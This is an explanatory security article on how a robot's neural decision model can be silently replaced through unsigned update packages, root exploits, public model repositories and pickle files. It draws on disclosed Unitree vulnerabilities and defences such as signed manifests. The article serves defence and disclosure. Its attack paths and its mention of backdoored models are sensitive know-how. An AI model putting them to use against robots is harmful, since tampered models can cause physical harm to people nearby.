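# Robot Firmware Signing and AI Model Updates: How a Robot's Decision-Making Model Can Be Silently Replaced, and How to Prevent It

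## What a robot update contains and who might tamper with it

A robot update is a package of files that a maker sends to robots already in service to fix faults, add functions or change how they behave. Traditionally the package held firmware, the software on the robot's own computers, from the boot code that runs at power-on to the operating system and control programs. Many newer robots also use a neural network to choose their movements, and the maker improves it by sending a replacement through the same servers, network connection, package format and on-robot installer. The usual defence against forged packages is firmware signing, in which the maker attaches to each package a value that nobody else can produce, and the robot rejects any package without one. If the robot doesn't check for this value, or checks its programs but not its neural network, an outsider who gets a package onto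 it can change how it decides, and the robot may well keep walking and reporting its status as before.

### The layers of a robot

*From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides a robot into four layers. The lowest holds the sensors, motors and power supply. The second holds the operating system, the drivers and the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. The third handles perception, planning and control, and includes the large neural networks. The top layer is mostly off the robot and consists of cloud servers, training systems and the pipeline that delivers updates over the air.

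*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes the Unitree G1, a production humanoid from a Chinese maker. The robot has a fairly ordinary Linux computer that runs separate services for motion, arms, voice, updates and state estimation (working out the robot's own posture and movement from its sensors). A supervising program starts these services in a fixed order, with networking and updates before the motion controller. The service that can replace the G1's other software therefore runs on the same computer as the motion controller and starts before it.

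The decision model is the neural network that turns camera images, instructions and sensor readings into the robot's next actions. The most important kind at present is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a function π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint state at time t, and Aₜ is a short run of future actions, which the robot carries out before it runs the model again. Training fixes π by setting the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it outputs. With different weights, the same images and instruction can produce a different movement. Some VLAs are a single network. Others pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the arms,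 or chain together separately trained models, so "the model" in an update may be more than one network.

The decision model rarely controls every motor itself. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) separates a planner, a learned policy and an analytic controller, which is control code that engineers write as explicit mathematics. In one system it describes, the planner picks a goal twice a second, the policy produces waypoints 30 times a second, and the controller follows them. Humanoids need this split for balance. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, uses NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 as its VLA. The model issues navigation, height and torso commands, which a separate whole-body controller converts into leg and waist control at 50 Hz. Its arm targets are passed on without this conversion. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a humanoid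 running Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device.

This division of labour can make a tampered model hard to notice. If someone replaces the VLA and leaves the balance controller alone, the robot still walks as steadily as before, but it may go to the wrong place, and its arms follow the new model's targets.

The lower layers of a robot's control system may contain weights as well as code. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by a humanoid maker, describes a balance controller that is a neural network with 10 million parameters. It runs at 1,000 Hz and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. It has about one three-hundredth as many parameters as a 3-billion-parameter VLA, so someone listing the robot's models could easily overlook it.

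### Why the model counts as data

A network's weights are data rather than processor instructions, and a separate program reads them from storage and does the arithmetic. The download page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B*, a 3-billion-parameter VLA, lists two weight files of 4.99 GB and 1.58 GB and a handful of configuration and statistics files, the largest of which is 263 kB. NVIDIA (2026) tells users to upgrade to the next version with a "drop-in swap", in which they point the model path at the new release and keep their existing robot configurations and workflows.

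Updating a robot's model separately from its program code is good engineering, but it also creates a security problem because the robot's behavior changes while its code stays the same. A security check that covers only executable programs, as most were built to do, would miss the change. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) accordingly counts pretrained models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model) among a robot's supply-chain dependencies, just like firmware and maps.

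Existing methods for protecting firmware updates can also protect a model's weights, if the robot's maker chooses to use them for the model. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, notes that the scheme used for firmware can also deliver arbitrary data.

The running example from here on is an invented warehouse fleet of 50 robots. Each robot has a VLA with 3 billion weights, at the small end of the 3 to 7 billion that Kadam and Parsa report for most recent models. Each weight takes 16 bits (2 bytes), the format listed for NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5 3B*, so the file is about 6 GB. The maker issues new weights every month, which means 600 installations a year across the fleet. At each installation, a robot has to accept or refuse 6 GB of numbers that no person can read.

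### What each protection proves

Product descriptions tend to run several different protections together under the word "secure". They prove different things to the robot that receives a package.

| Protection | What a successful check tells the robot | Who can make a package that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | By itself, nothing reliable about who made the package; it keeps outsiders from reading the contents | At least anyone who has the encryption key |
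| Checksum | Accidental damage in transit is unlikely | Anyone |
| Hash | The file matches a given fingerprint | Anyone who can also supply the fingerprint |
| Shared-key authentication code | Somebody with the shared key made this exact file | The maker, and anyone who extracts the key from a robot |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key signed this exact file | Only someone who can use the private key |

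Successful decryption doesn't prove that an update package came from the maker. Every robot in the fleet needs the key to decrypt its packages, and with the usual kind of encryption the same key can also encrypt them, so anyone who extracts it from a robot can make a package that the robot will decrypt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a similar weakness in Unitree's update packages. Moran rightly requires deployments to authenticate firmware and protect its integrity, but treats confidentiality as optional.

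A checksum is a short number computed from the file to catch transmission errors. It doesn't protect against deliberate tampering, because someone who alters the file can compute a new checksum. A hash is much stronger, since with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. But a hash sent with the file still doesn't show where the file came from, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too.

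To make an authentication code, the maker combines the file with a secret key that the robot also holds. The robot repeats the calculation and compares the results. Anyone who can check a code can therefore also produce one, so if all 50 robots hold the same key, someone who steals one robot can forge packages for the other 49. With a digital signature, the maker signs with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the robots hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

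In practice, makers combine hashes and signatures by signing a manifest, a small list of the files in a release and the conditions for installing them. The IETF's *RFC 9124* sets out what a manifest should contain and which threats it should address. Under this scheme, the maker computes the hash of the large file, writes it into the manifest and signs only the manifest. The robot checks that signature, computes the hash of the 6 GB it has downloaded and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. Because the signed manifest contains the hash of the weights, its signature covers every byte of them.

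Even a valid signature does not show whether the file is the newest version or whether the maker built it for this model of robot. Moran lists both among the questions a device must settle using other information in the manifest. A signature also does not show whether the network in the file behaves well.

### Four attacker positions

How much these protections help depends on what the attacker can access. Four kinds of access cover most cases, and an attacker may well use one to gain another.

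An attacker with physical or administrator access can open the robot, plug into it, or log in with an account that can change its software. This could be a maintenance contractor or someone in the operator's IT department. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots that run on language models, includes a person who uses a maintenance window to rewrite the controller's firmware, altering safety limits or disabling protective functions. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security, points out that humanoids work in hospitals and public venues, where a stranger can reach the casing and ports without breaking in. It also describes an experiment on an industrial robot whose hand-held operator terminal loaded an unsigned boot image. The researchers installed their own firmware on the terminal, where it survived a restart and showed the operator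 a false picture of the robot's state.

The second position is root access gained through another flaw. Root is the account with unrestricted control of a Linux system, and an attacker may reach it through a bug unrelated to updates, such as one in a voice or networking service. The attacker can then overwrite the stored weights directly, without using the update channel. The installer's signature check will not catch this because the installer never runs. The IETF describes a similar attack, in which the firmware is swapped after the device has finished verifying the manifest. It says this probably requires physical access, though a remote exploit could also do it, and recommends that the device verify its firmware again at start-up.

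Someone in the third position controls the delivery path, such as the download server, a hosting company's mirror, the warehouse Wi-Fi, or the USB stick that a technician carries from robot to robot. According to the IETF, an attacker on the network path can read, alter, or block packages and manifests. Signatures let a robot reject altered files, but they don't stop an attacker from withholding an update, which can leave the robot on an old, faulty version for months. The robots' status reports travel the same path, so unless the robots protect those too, the operator may see reports that all 50 updates succeeded when none did.

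An attacker on the network can also tamper with messages between the robot and a remote service that does part of its reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large pretrained models, distinguishes this from a compromised file that the robot loads. Every file on the robot can be genuine during such an attack. Some designs are vulnerable to it. Kadam and Parsa, for example, describe Gemini Robotics as split between a network in the cloud and an action decoder on the robot. Signing the weights on such a robot protects only the part of the decision model stored there.

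The fourth position is the ability to sign as the maker. An attacker can steal the private key, but the IETF stresses that indirect access to it is enough. A maker may keep its key inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the server that sends the requests can still have manifests signed at will. An attacker can also alter the file before the maker signs it, by planting malware on a developer's computer or, as Surve and colleagues describe, by tampering with the automated system that builds releases. In all of these cases the signature is genuine, and the robot is working as designed when it accepts the package.

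The number of robots an attacker can affect depends greatly on the attacker's position. Someone who opens one warehouse robot can change only that robot. Someone who controls the update server can send altered weights to all 50 if the robots don't check signatures, but can only withhold updates or resend old ones if they do. Someone who can sign as the maker can reach every robot of that type the maker has sold. A poor design can remove these differences. The shared authentication key is the clearest case, because it lets someone with physical access to one robot sign for all of them.

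### Approved by whom

Even a genuine update from the maker may not satisfy the fleet's operator. The IETF treats it as a separate threat when a device installs firmware that its owner or operator has not approved, even if the maker issued it properly. In its example, an owner relies on a feature for a safety function, perhaps without the maker's knowledge, and a routine update removes that feature. A monthly change of weights makes this problem worse, because even the maker may not be able to list everything the new network does differently. The IETF proposes separating the right to author an update from the right to qualify it as fit for use, and having the device require proof of both before it installs anything.

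Signing the package helps ensure that each of the 50 robots runs only a model its maker or owner has approved, but a signature alone does not stop an attacker who has root access or a stolen signing key. Approval may not be enough either, because a model can already contain a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger) when it is signed.

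## Tracing every path by which a model can reach the robot

Protecting a robot's decision model requires knowing where its weights are stored and who can change them. Weights often reach the robot by a route other than the firmware update, so an inventory works better if it starts from the stored file. The inventory then lists which program reads the file, which programs and accounts can write to it, and what the robot checks before it uses the new contents.

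### Why weights travel apart from firmware

Size is one reason to keep the model out of the firmware image. Many update systems keep two complete copies of the robot's software, so the robot can return to the old one if the new one fails to start. If the warehouse fleet's 6 GB model were part of the firmware image, the two copies of the model alone would take 12 GB. The Unitree G1 has 32 GB of storage in total, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a short companion to the longer report on that robot. Every small fix to a motor driver would also mean sending the model again, 300 GB across 50 robots, unless the maker could send only the differences.

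The other reason is how often each part changes. The warehouse maker retrains its model every month but may leave the boot code alone for a year. New firmware usually needs a restart and another round of hardware tests, whereas a program can load new weights by closing one file and opening another. Engineers prefer the quicker route. But the firmware installer or the boot code usually checks the signature, and a file that the model-loading program fetches itself passes through neither.

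Robot models from outside suppliers tend to arrive this way, including NVIDIA's GR00T, which has a public download page. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot models, offers its models through openpi, an open-source package. By default, openpi downloads the weights from cloud storage the first time a program needs them, then keeps a local copy. Google introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device to selected testers in 2025, so a buyer has to ask the supplier how that model's files arrive. In all three cases, the company that trains the model usually doesn't make the robot. The robot maker's firmware signature doesn't cover such a model unless somebody repackages it.

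### The paths one by one

The table lists the usual paths and the check typically applied to each. A particular robot's checks may be stronger or weaker, and most robots have several of these paths.

| Path | Who can put a model there | Check it typically meets |
|---|---|---|
| Full firmware image | The maker's release team | The firmware signature, if the robot checks one |
| Separate model package | The maker's model team, or whoever controls the model server | Whatever the model installer does, sometimes only a checksum |
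| Public model repository | The repository's owner, the hosting company, or a thief with the owner's login | An encrypted connection; a fixed hash only if the operator sets one |
| App or skill store | Any developer the store accepts | The store's review |
| Developer or support login | Anyone with the account | The login itself |
| Second on-board computer | That computer's administrator, often the buyer | Its own checks, if it has any |
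| Maker's cloud | The maker's staff, or anyone who breaks into the service | None on the robot |

A model inside the full firmware image automatically gets the same protection as the rest of the image. But the image may contain only a starting model, and at power-on a program may look for a newer one in another folder or on a server. The inventory should record which model the robot uses if it finds both.

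A separate model package may come from the same servers as the firmware but go through a different installer. It's worth asking the maker whether that installer runs the same signature check, since a shared server doesn't guarantee it.

The owner of a public repository can replace the file behind a model's name, so a robot that asks for the newest version gets whatever is there that day. The encrypted connection shows only that the file came from the hosting company. An operator can remove most of this risk by choosing one exact revision, recording its hash and serving the fleet from its own copy. Research habits make these steps easy to forget. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026), a conference report, describes LeRobot, an open-source library from the hosting company Hugging Face that covers everything from collecting training data to running a model on hardware. LeRobot's technical lead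 has acknowledged that the project historically put research ahead of security.

A skill store can give an attacker access to a model's weights even if the store offers no models. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, examined Unitree's four-legged Go2, which lets owners program actions by assembling ready-made blocks in a phone app. On one firmware version, the service that handled these programs would run arbitrary code as root, and code with root access can overwrite a model file. Unitree later introduced strict review of the scripts that people upload to its marketplace.

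Makers often keep a login for repairs. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that security researcher Andreas Makris found the same root password on every Yarbo robotic lawnmower. If an owner changes the password, the next update restores the original. Yarbo told Makris that it had deliberately built in this access to help solve customers' problems. The company later fixed some faults in its app, but SlashGear reported that the most serious faults, which were in the mower's firmware, remained. An update that restores a shared password weakens every robot that installs it, even if the update is properly signed.

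Makers often include a second on-board computer when they want to keep their balance software closed but let the buyer add a model. The buyer's computer sends movement requests to the maker's computer over a cable inside the robot. A signature check on the maker's computer protects the balance software but not the buyer's VLA, which decides where the robot goes.

When a robot's model runs in the cloud, the maker can change how the robot decides without sending it anything, so checking the robot's own files can't reveal the change. A flaw in the cloud service can also affect a whole fleet at once. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes an engineer who was building his own remote control for a DJI vacuum in February 2026 and found that he could control about 6,700 of them, because DJI's servers did not properly check who was allowed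 to control them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a related flaw in Shark's vacuums that let someone use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. Shark fixed this on its servers by July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything. These flaws let people send commands rather than replace a model, but a cloud-hosted model depends on the same kind of access control.

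### Taking the inventory on a real robot

An assessor with administrator access can fill in most of this table in a day or two. The assessor can start by listing the large files in storage, noting which running programs have them open, and recording which accounts can write to them. This search can miss small networks. Figure's balance controller, for example, would take only about 20 MB at 2 bytes per weight, too small to appear in a search for files over 100 MB.

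The setting that specifies the model's location also belongs on the list. Anyone who can edit that one line can switch the robot to a different model without changing the original file, which will still pass a hash check.

Two simple experiments find paths that a file search misses. The assessor can record the hashes of all the model files, install an update, restart the robot and see which hashes have changed. They can also secure the robot so that it can't fall or hit anyone, disconnect it from the internet and see which functions stop. Anything that stops probably depends on a remote service, and the maker should then say whether a model runs there.

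### File formats that can run code

The format of a model file determines how much harm it can do when opened. Many machine-learning tools have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and an instruction can call almost any function available to the program. Opening a malicious file can therefore run the attacker's code with all the permissions of the program that opened it, before the model produces any movement.

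Other formats hold only numbers. The best known is safetensors, whose files begin with an index of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader just copies the numbers into memory, so the format gives an attacker no way to run code, though a bug in the loader could still cause trouble. Some formats fall in between. A model compiled for a particular chip may contain machine code, and some model repositories include Python files that the loader will run if the user allows it. An inventory should therefore record the format of every file in a release.

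LeRobot's software can split the work between a robot and a separate server that runs the model. Because the two exchanged pickle data over a network connection without checking who was at the other end, anyone who could reach that connection could run code on the machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, has severity scores between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10 and affects versions up to 0.5.1. When Tech Times reported on it in June 2026, the developers had written a fix but had not included it in a stable release. A rule that allows only safetensors model files would not stop an attack through this flaw, because the dangerous data arrives in network messages.

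A numbers-only format also doesn't verify that the numbers are the right ones. If an attacker replaces the warehouse VLA with another network of the same shape, a safetensors loader will open it without an error. The format prevents the file from running code on the computer when it loads, but the replacement model still controls the robot's arms.

### The Unitree G1 as a worked example

The G1 is one of the few humanoids whose internals outside researchers have described in detail. Mayoral-Vilches took one apart and found a Rockchip RK3588, an eight-core processor of the ARM type used in phones. He identifies it as the main platform for high-level control and running AI models. He also describes two computers in the robot and connections to Unitree's cloud and a phone app.

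The G1's supervising program, master_service, manages 26 services, 22 of which start in the normal sequence. The motion and update services matter most for an inventory of models. The main motion service, ai_sport, was the busiest program on the robot, using about one and a half processor cores. One component of the update services keeps a connection open to outside servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that these servers handle status reports and coordinate updates.

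The status reports would be little help in spotting a replaced model, because the ones the researchers captured did not identify the weights in use. They were sent every 300 seconds and contained battery readings, joint torques and temperatures, the body's orientation, processor and memory load, and a list of which services were switched on.

The supervising program reads its list of services from encrypted configuration files. Those files are another path, because someone who can rewrite them may be able to start a different program in place of the real one. The outer layer of encryption uses the same key on every G1, and the researchers recovered that key. They only partly worked out the inner layer, which depends on each robot's hardware identifiers.

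The chat service has its own connection to a remote server. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, this connection carries conversation transcripts and control messages, and the robot does not verify the server's certificate, the digital document that identifies it. An attacker on the network path could therefore pose as the server. The attacker might then be able to choose the robot's movements, depending on what the motion software accepts from the chat service, but the researchers did not demonstrate this.

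The location of the weights is much less clear. The directory listing in Mayoral-Vilches has a folder for each service's programs and folders for configuration, communication between services and hardware identifiers, but none for models. If ai_sport uses a neural network, its weights could be inside the program file, beside it in the same folder, or somewhere else. A check on program files would cover the weights if they are inside the program file, but could miss them if they are stored separately.

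The RK3588 board has 8 GB of memory, and the voice service alone was using 1.15 GB when Mayoral-Vilches measured it. A 6 GB VLA like the warehouse fleet's would barely fit beside the other services, so an owner who added one would probably put it on a second computer or a remote server, where an inventory limited to the main board would miss it.

### Flaws that bypass the update channel

An attacker who gained root without using an update package could overwrite the stored weights, even if the check on those packages were perfect. Within about a year, researchers found several ways to get root on Unitree's robots.

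*Cybersecurity AI* describes the first of these, known as UniPwn, which became public in 2025. Unitree's robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth when an owner first sets them up. They did not properly check what they received, and the keys meant to protect the exchange were identical across the affected models. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore run commands as root. The flaw affected the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots.

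In October 2025 Laflamme and a colleague found another route on the Go2, now listed as CVE-2026-27509. The robot's internal message system accepted commands from the local network without a login, and one of those commands ran code as root. When Unitree asked them to try the attack on a newer firmware version, it failed because that version no longer exposed the messages they had used. But the newer version still contained the vulnerable code, and the same day they reached it through the phone app's stored data, a route that became CVE-2026-27510.

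Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 in February 2026, about four months after the first report. Laflamme praises the company's security team for replying promptly, but he expects CVE-2026-27509 to stay open on the EDU version, which is sold for research and teaching, because of what that version offers its users. Owners of the EDU version should assume that anyone on the robot's network can change its software, including its model.

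UniBLEed, which Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, comprises two separate routes to root on the computer that controls the G1 EDU's movement. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*, a vulnerability record from Croatia's national computer emergency team, covers the route from the local network. This route needs no login and is rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It reaches the movement computer by combining three weaknesses, one of them in how the robot's chat service handles uploaded files.

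The other route, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the attacker needed the target robot's secret key, and that Unitree's cloud service would give this key to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room. In a warehouse with 50 robots of one type, an attacker who got into one robot this way might reach many of the others.

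Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before the disclosure. This blocked the Bluetooth attack as demonstrated, but not the route from the local network. It also did not stop anyone who already had a robot's key, as the Russian security magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) pointed out. In early September, Хакер could not establish which public firmware version, if any, contained the remaining patches. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not tested it himself. Owners should install that version or a later one, but no published test confirms that it works.

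Other companies' robots have such flaws too, and Unitree's may get more attention because researchers can afford them. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people in factories, had to fix a similar problem in its PolyScope 5 software. According to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*, anyone who could reach one of the software's network services could run commands on the controller without logging in. The attack works only if that service is switched on, and nobody had reported one in practice. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, but owners have to install it.

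### How common such flaws are

A public database launched on 2 December 2026 gives a rough idea of how often robots have weaknesses of this kind. In it, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, collects published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
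|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, all types | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required physical access to the hardware. A locked door or a sealed casing therefore does little against most of them, and the robot's network connections deserve at least as much attention as its physical security. In AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than in robots.

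These numbers reflect what researchers chose to examine and publish, so they don't measure what fraction of robots in service are vulnerable. Flaws that need physical access may be rare in the database partly because finding them means buying a robot and opening it. The source also has a commercial interest in the subject, because the security firm VicOne helped build the database. Researchers from a VicOne laboratory also organise the group's event, Robotic Hacking Village, according to the event's own description.

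The figure for fixes also needs careful reading, because "no confirmed fix" can mean that the maker repaired the flaw but nobody published proof. The G1 EDU was in roughly that position after September. Even in such cases, somebody assessing a robot still needs the maker to name the firmware version that fixes each known flaw, and then has to check that every robot in the fleet is running it.

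## Testing whether an update package proves who made it

An update package proves who made it only if nobody else could have made one that the robot accepts. The clearest published failure of this kind in a robot is CVE-2026-1442, a weakness in Unitree's update packages. Andreas Makris, who also found the shared password on Yarbo's mowers, discovered it. Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group authorized to assign numbers in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, published the details in February 2026.

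### Encryption without a signature

Unitree encrypts its packages with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The robot's update program calculates the key for each package from a value in the package and constants built into the program. The package has no digital signature. It does contain an MD5 hash, which AHA! calls a "signature" in its outline of the format, but calculating that hash requires no secret.

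When a package arrives, the robot calculates the key, decrypts the contents, checks them against the MD5 value and installs them. The encryption hides the contents from someone who intercepts a package and knows nothing else about it. The MD5 check catches accidental damage and careless changes to the encrypted bytes.

But the constants are in every robot. Anyone who buys one, or gets hold of its update program, can extract them and calculate the same key. They can then read the package and, because the cipher is symmetric, use the same key to encrypt different contents. They can also supply a matching MD5 value, so the altered package passes the robot's checks. As AHA! explains, the robot cannot distinguish a package made by Unitree from one made by an attacker or a hobbyist.

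AHA! suggests fixing this with signature checking. A stronger cipher or a newer hash than MD5 would not have fixed it, because either would still depend on information that every robot contains.

The outer encryption on the G1's configuration files, which uses one key across all units, has the same weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee who wrote a file. It also encrypts each small block separately, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption, which reveals patterns in the contents.

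### What AHA! showed

Makris approached AHA! on 30 December 2025. The flaw was demonstrated at the group's meeting on 26 February 2026, and AHA! published it the same day, along with a working tool. MITRE (2026), which maintains the CVE catalogue, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10.

That score assumes an easy, local attack that needs no account on the robot but requires a user to take some part. In this scoring system, "local" includes getting somebody else to open a file, so the attacker need not be beside the robot. In the warehouse, the user could be a technician who installs updates on 50 robots every month and has no way to tell a forged package from a real one.

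The evidence is strong for some claims about this flaw and thin for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider can open and read a package | Shown, with a public tool |
| An outsider can alter a package and have the robot treat it as valid | Shown, according to AHA! |
| A forged package can replace the whole operating system | AHA! gives this as a consequence, for someone with special access to a robot |
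| The flaw affects every robot Unitree sells | AHA! says it "appears to" |
| An attacker can deliver a forged package without the owner's knowledge | Not shown; MITRE's record notes no publicly documented method |
| Someone has replaced a robot's decision model this way | Not shown |

AHA! doesn't say which robot was used in the demonstration or what the altered package did to it. It is also unclear which robots are affected. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, lists only versions of the four-legged Go1 and Go2. That may only mean that nobody has added other robots, so the list doesn't show that the G1 humanoid is unaffected.

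A forged package that can overwrite the whole operating system can also replace the robot's decision model if its weights are stored on the same computer. It could not directly reach a model on a second computer or in the cloud.

OpenCVE, a site that tracks the catalogue, showed in May 2026 that the flaw was not on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, and put the predicted chance of attack at less than 1%. Both are mildly reassuring but depend on somebody noticing and reporting attacks. An owner might not notice an attack that uses this flaw, since the G1 status reports that researchers captured didn't identify the weights in use.

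### VicOne's stronger claim

The security firm VicOne goes further in *Defending the Robotic Brain*, writing that a malicious AI model "can be installed silently" through the robot's own update mechanism. AHA!'s findings support this claim if "silently" means that an operator may start an update without knowing that somebody has altered the package. The robot would treat the package as genuine, and the installation would probably look normal.

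VicOne seems to mean something stronger, however. A second article, VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, says that the flaw "closes the delivery loop" and that forged images are silently delivered through the maker's over-the-air channel. This goes beyond the evidence, because CVE-2026-1442 concerns what the robot accepts once a package arrives, and nobody has publicly demonstrated getting a package there unnoticed.

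Unitree's packages had no signature. The same article misdescribes this flaw when it says the case shows that "the signing infrastructure can be compromised" and warns against relying only on firmware signing for that reason. A maker whose signing key is stolen has to replace the key and guard the new one better. Unitree's robots need to start checking signatures, because even a well-guarded key does not protect a robot that never checks them.

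VicOne's advice is still sound, but for a different reason. An attacker may alter a file before the maker signs it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware in lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light), says a signature proves that an image is authentic, "not that its code is benign". VicOne also recommends checking weights against known-good hashes before each update. That helps if the operator gets the hashes by a route the attacker doesn't control.

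### The missing delivery step

VicOne's underlying argument is worth taking seriously because CVE-2026-1442 lets an attacker make a package that the robot will accept. With a second flaw, in how updates are delivered, the attacker could get that package onto the robot. Researchers have found related weaknesses.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Go2's phone app in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*. When the app connected to Unitree's cloud, it accepted any server certificate, so an attacker on the network could read and change its traffic. But the researchers did not show that firmware downloads use this connection, and the robot may fetch its updates separately.

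The G1's chat connection has a similar weakness. Mayoral-Vilches also found that every account on the robot could read a file containing a private key used to log in to Unitree's messaging servers. That key might let an attacker pose as a robot to Unitree, but delivering a forged update would require posing as Unitree to a robot, which the key alone doesn't allow.

Breaking into the update server would be a more direct way. VicOne compares this with a March 2026 campaign in which a group called TeamPCP compromised several widely used developer tools within days. The compromised packages were available for about three hours. None of the targets was a robot maker, but the campaign shows that attackers do take over trusted distribution points. If Unitree's update server were compromised in the same way, the company's robots would have no signature check to stop the forged packages.

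Other flaws may add little to CVE-2026-1442, because an attacker who can exploit them may not need a forged update package. An attacker who gets root, for example through the flaws covered in SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026), doesn't need one. Someone with a USB cable may not need one either, since Huang and colleagues found that they could read and write the storage on the Go2's main board over USB without a password. A signature check in the installer would not have stopped them.

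Until the packages are signed, the warehouse operator has to rely partly on the delivery route for protection. The operator could serve the whole fleet from one recorded copy of each update, as with models from a public repository. Downloading the update again over an unrelated network and comparing the hashes would reveal tampering on one of the two connections, but not a compromised server, which would send the same forged file both times.

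### Unitree's response

AHA! did not tell Unitree about the flaw before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to vulnerability reports. Makris had some grounds for this. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), he and Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 about UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw, but made little progress, and Unitree stopped replying in July. Makris also mentioned bad experiences over a backdoor he had found earlier in the Go1. Mayoral-Vilches, who had no part in publishing UniPwn, told the magazine that Unitree had ignored previous reports and repeated attempts at contact.

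By the time Makris went to AHA!, however, Unitree had changed its approach. On 29 September 2025 it said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes for the problems users had found, and on 19 November it opened a security response centre. By 18 November its security team had reproduced both Go2 flaws that Laflamme had reported, less than three weeks after he first contacted the company. However, a report he had given only to Unitree reached a researcher at a Chinese security lab, who posted it on X.

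A private report in December would therefore have had a reasonable chance of getting an answer. Because AHA! published without sending one, Unitree had no time to prepare a fix before the tool for altering packages became public. Owners did at least learn not to trust the packages.

There is no public sign that Unitree has since added signatures. OpenCVE listed no remedy or advisory in May 2026, and NIST's entry cited nothing from Unitree as of August. The company has released new firmware since February, including the September version for the G1, and could have added signatures without announcing it. An owner should assume it hasn't until Unitree says it has and someone has tested the claim.

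Adding signature checks to robots already in service is awkward because the first version that checks signatures has to arrive as a package the old installer accepts, and the old installer also accepts forgeries. Makris warned IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant a program that blocks new firmware without the user knowing. An already compromised robot might therefore report the new version while still running the old one. The new installer must also reject packages in the old unsigned format, which an attacker could otherwise keep using, and block downgrades to versions that accept them.

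### Other makers

There are few published tests of other robot makers' packages. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reviewed 130 publications and found only a handful of experimental security studies that applied directly to four-legged robots.

Universal Robots had a comparable problem with add-ons for its factory arms. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists CVE-2020-10266, in which the arms made no integrity checks when installing add-ons from UR+, the maker's platform for other companies' products, so an attacker would not have needed to extract a key. A related entry, CVE-2020-10290, describes these add-ons as running with unlimited privileges, so a malicious one could presumably have changed other software on the controller. Both CVE numbers date from 2020, and a buyer would have to ask what the current software checks.

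Boston Dynamics appears to do much better with Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. Sabouri reports that the company protects Spot's firmware with signed hash trees. To build a hash tree, the maker divides the software into blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of those hashes until one remains, which it signs. The robot can then check any block as it reads it, without first reading all the software. Sabouri also reports that each Spot has its own keys, whereas Unitree's robots have shared credentials across whole fleets.

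The comparison is uneven because the findings about Unitree and Universal Robots come from people looking for flaws, whereas Sabouri relied on public documents for Spot and warns that these may not match what a maker has built. A more expensive robot may have few published flaws only because few people have looked for them.

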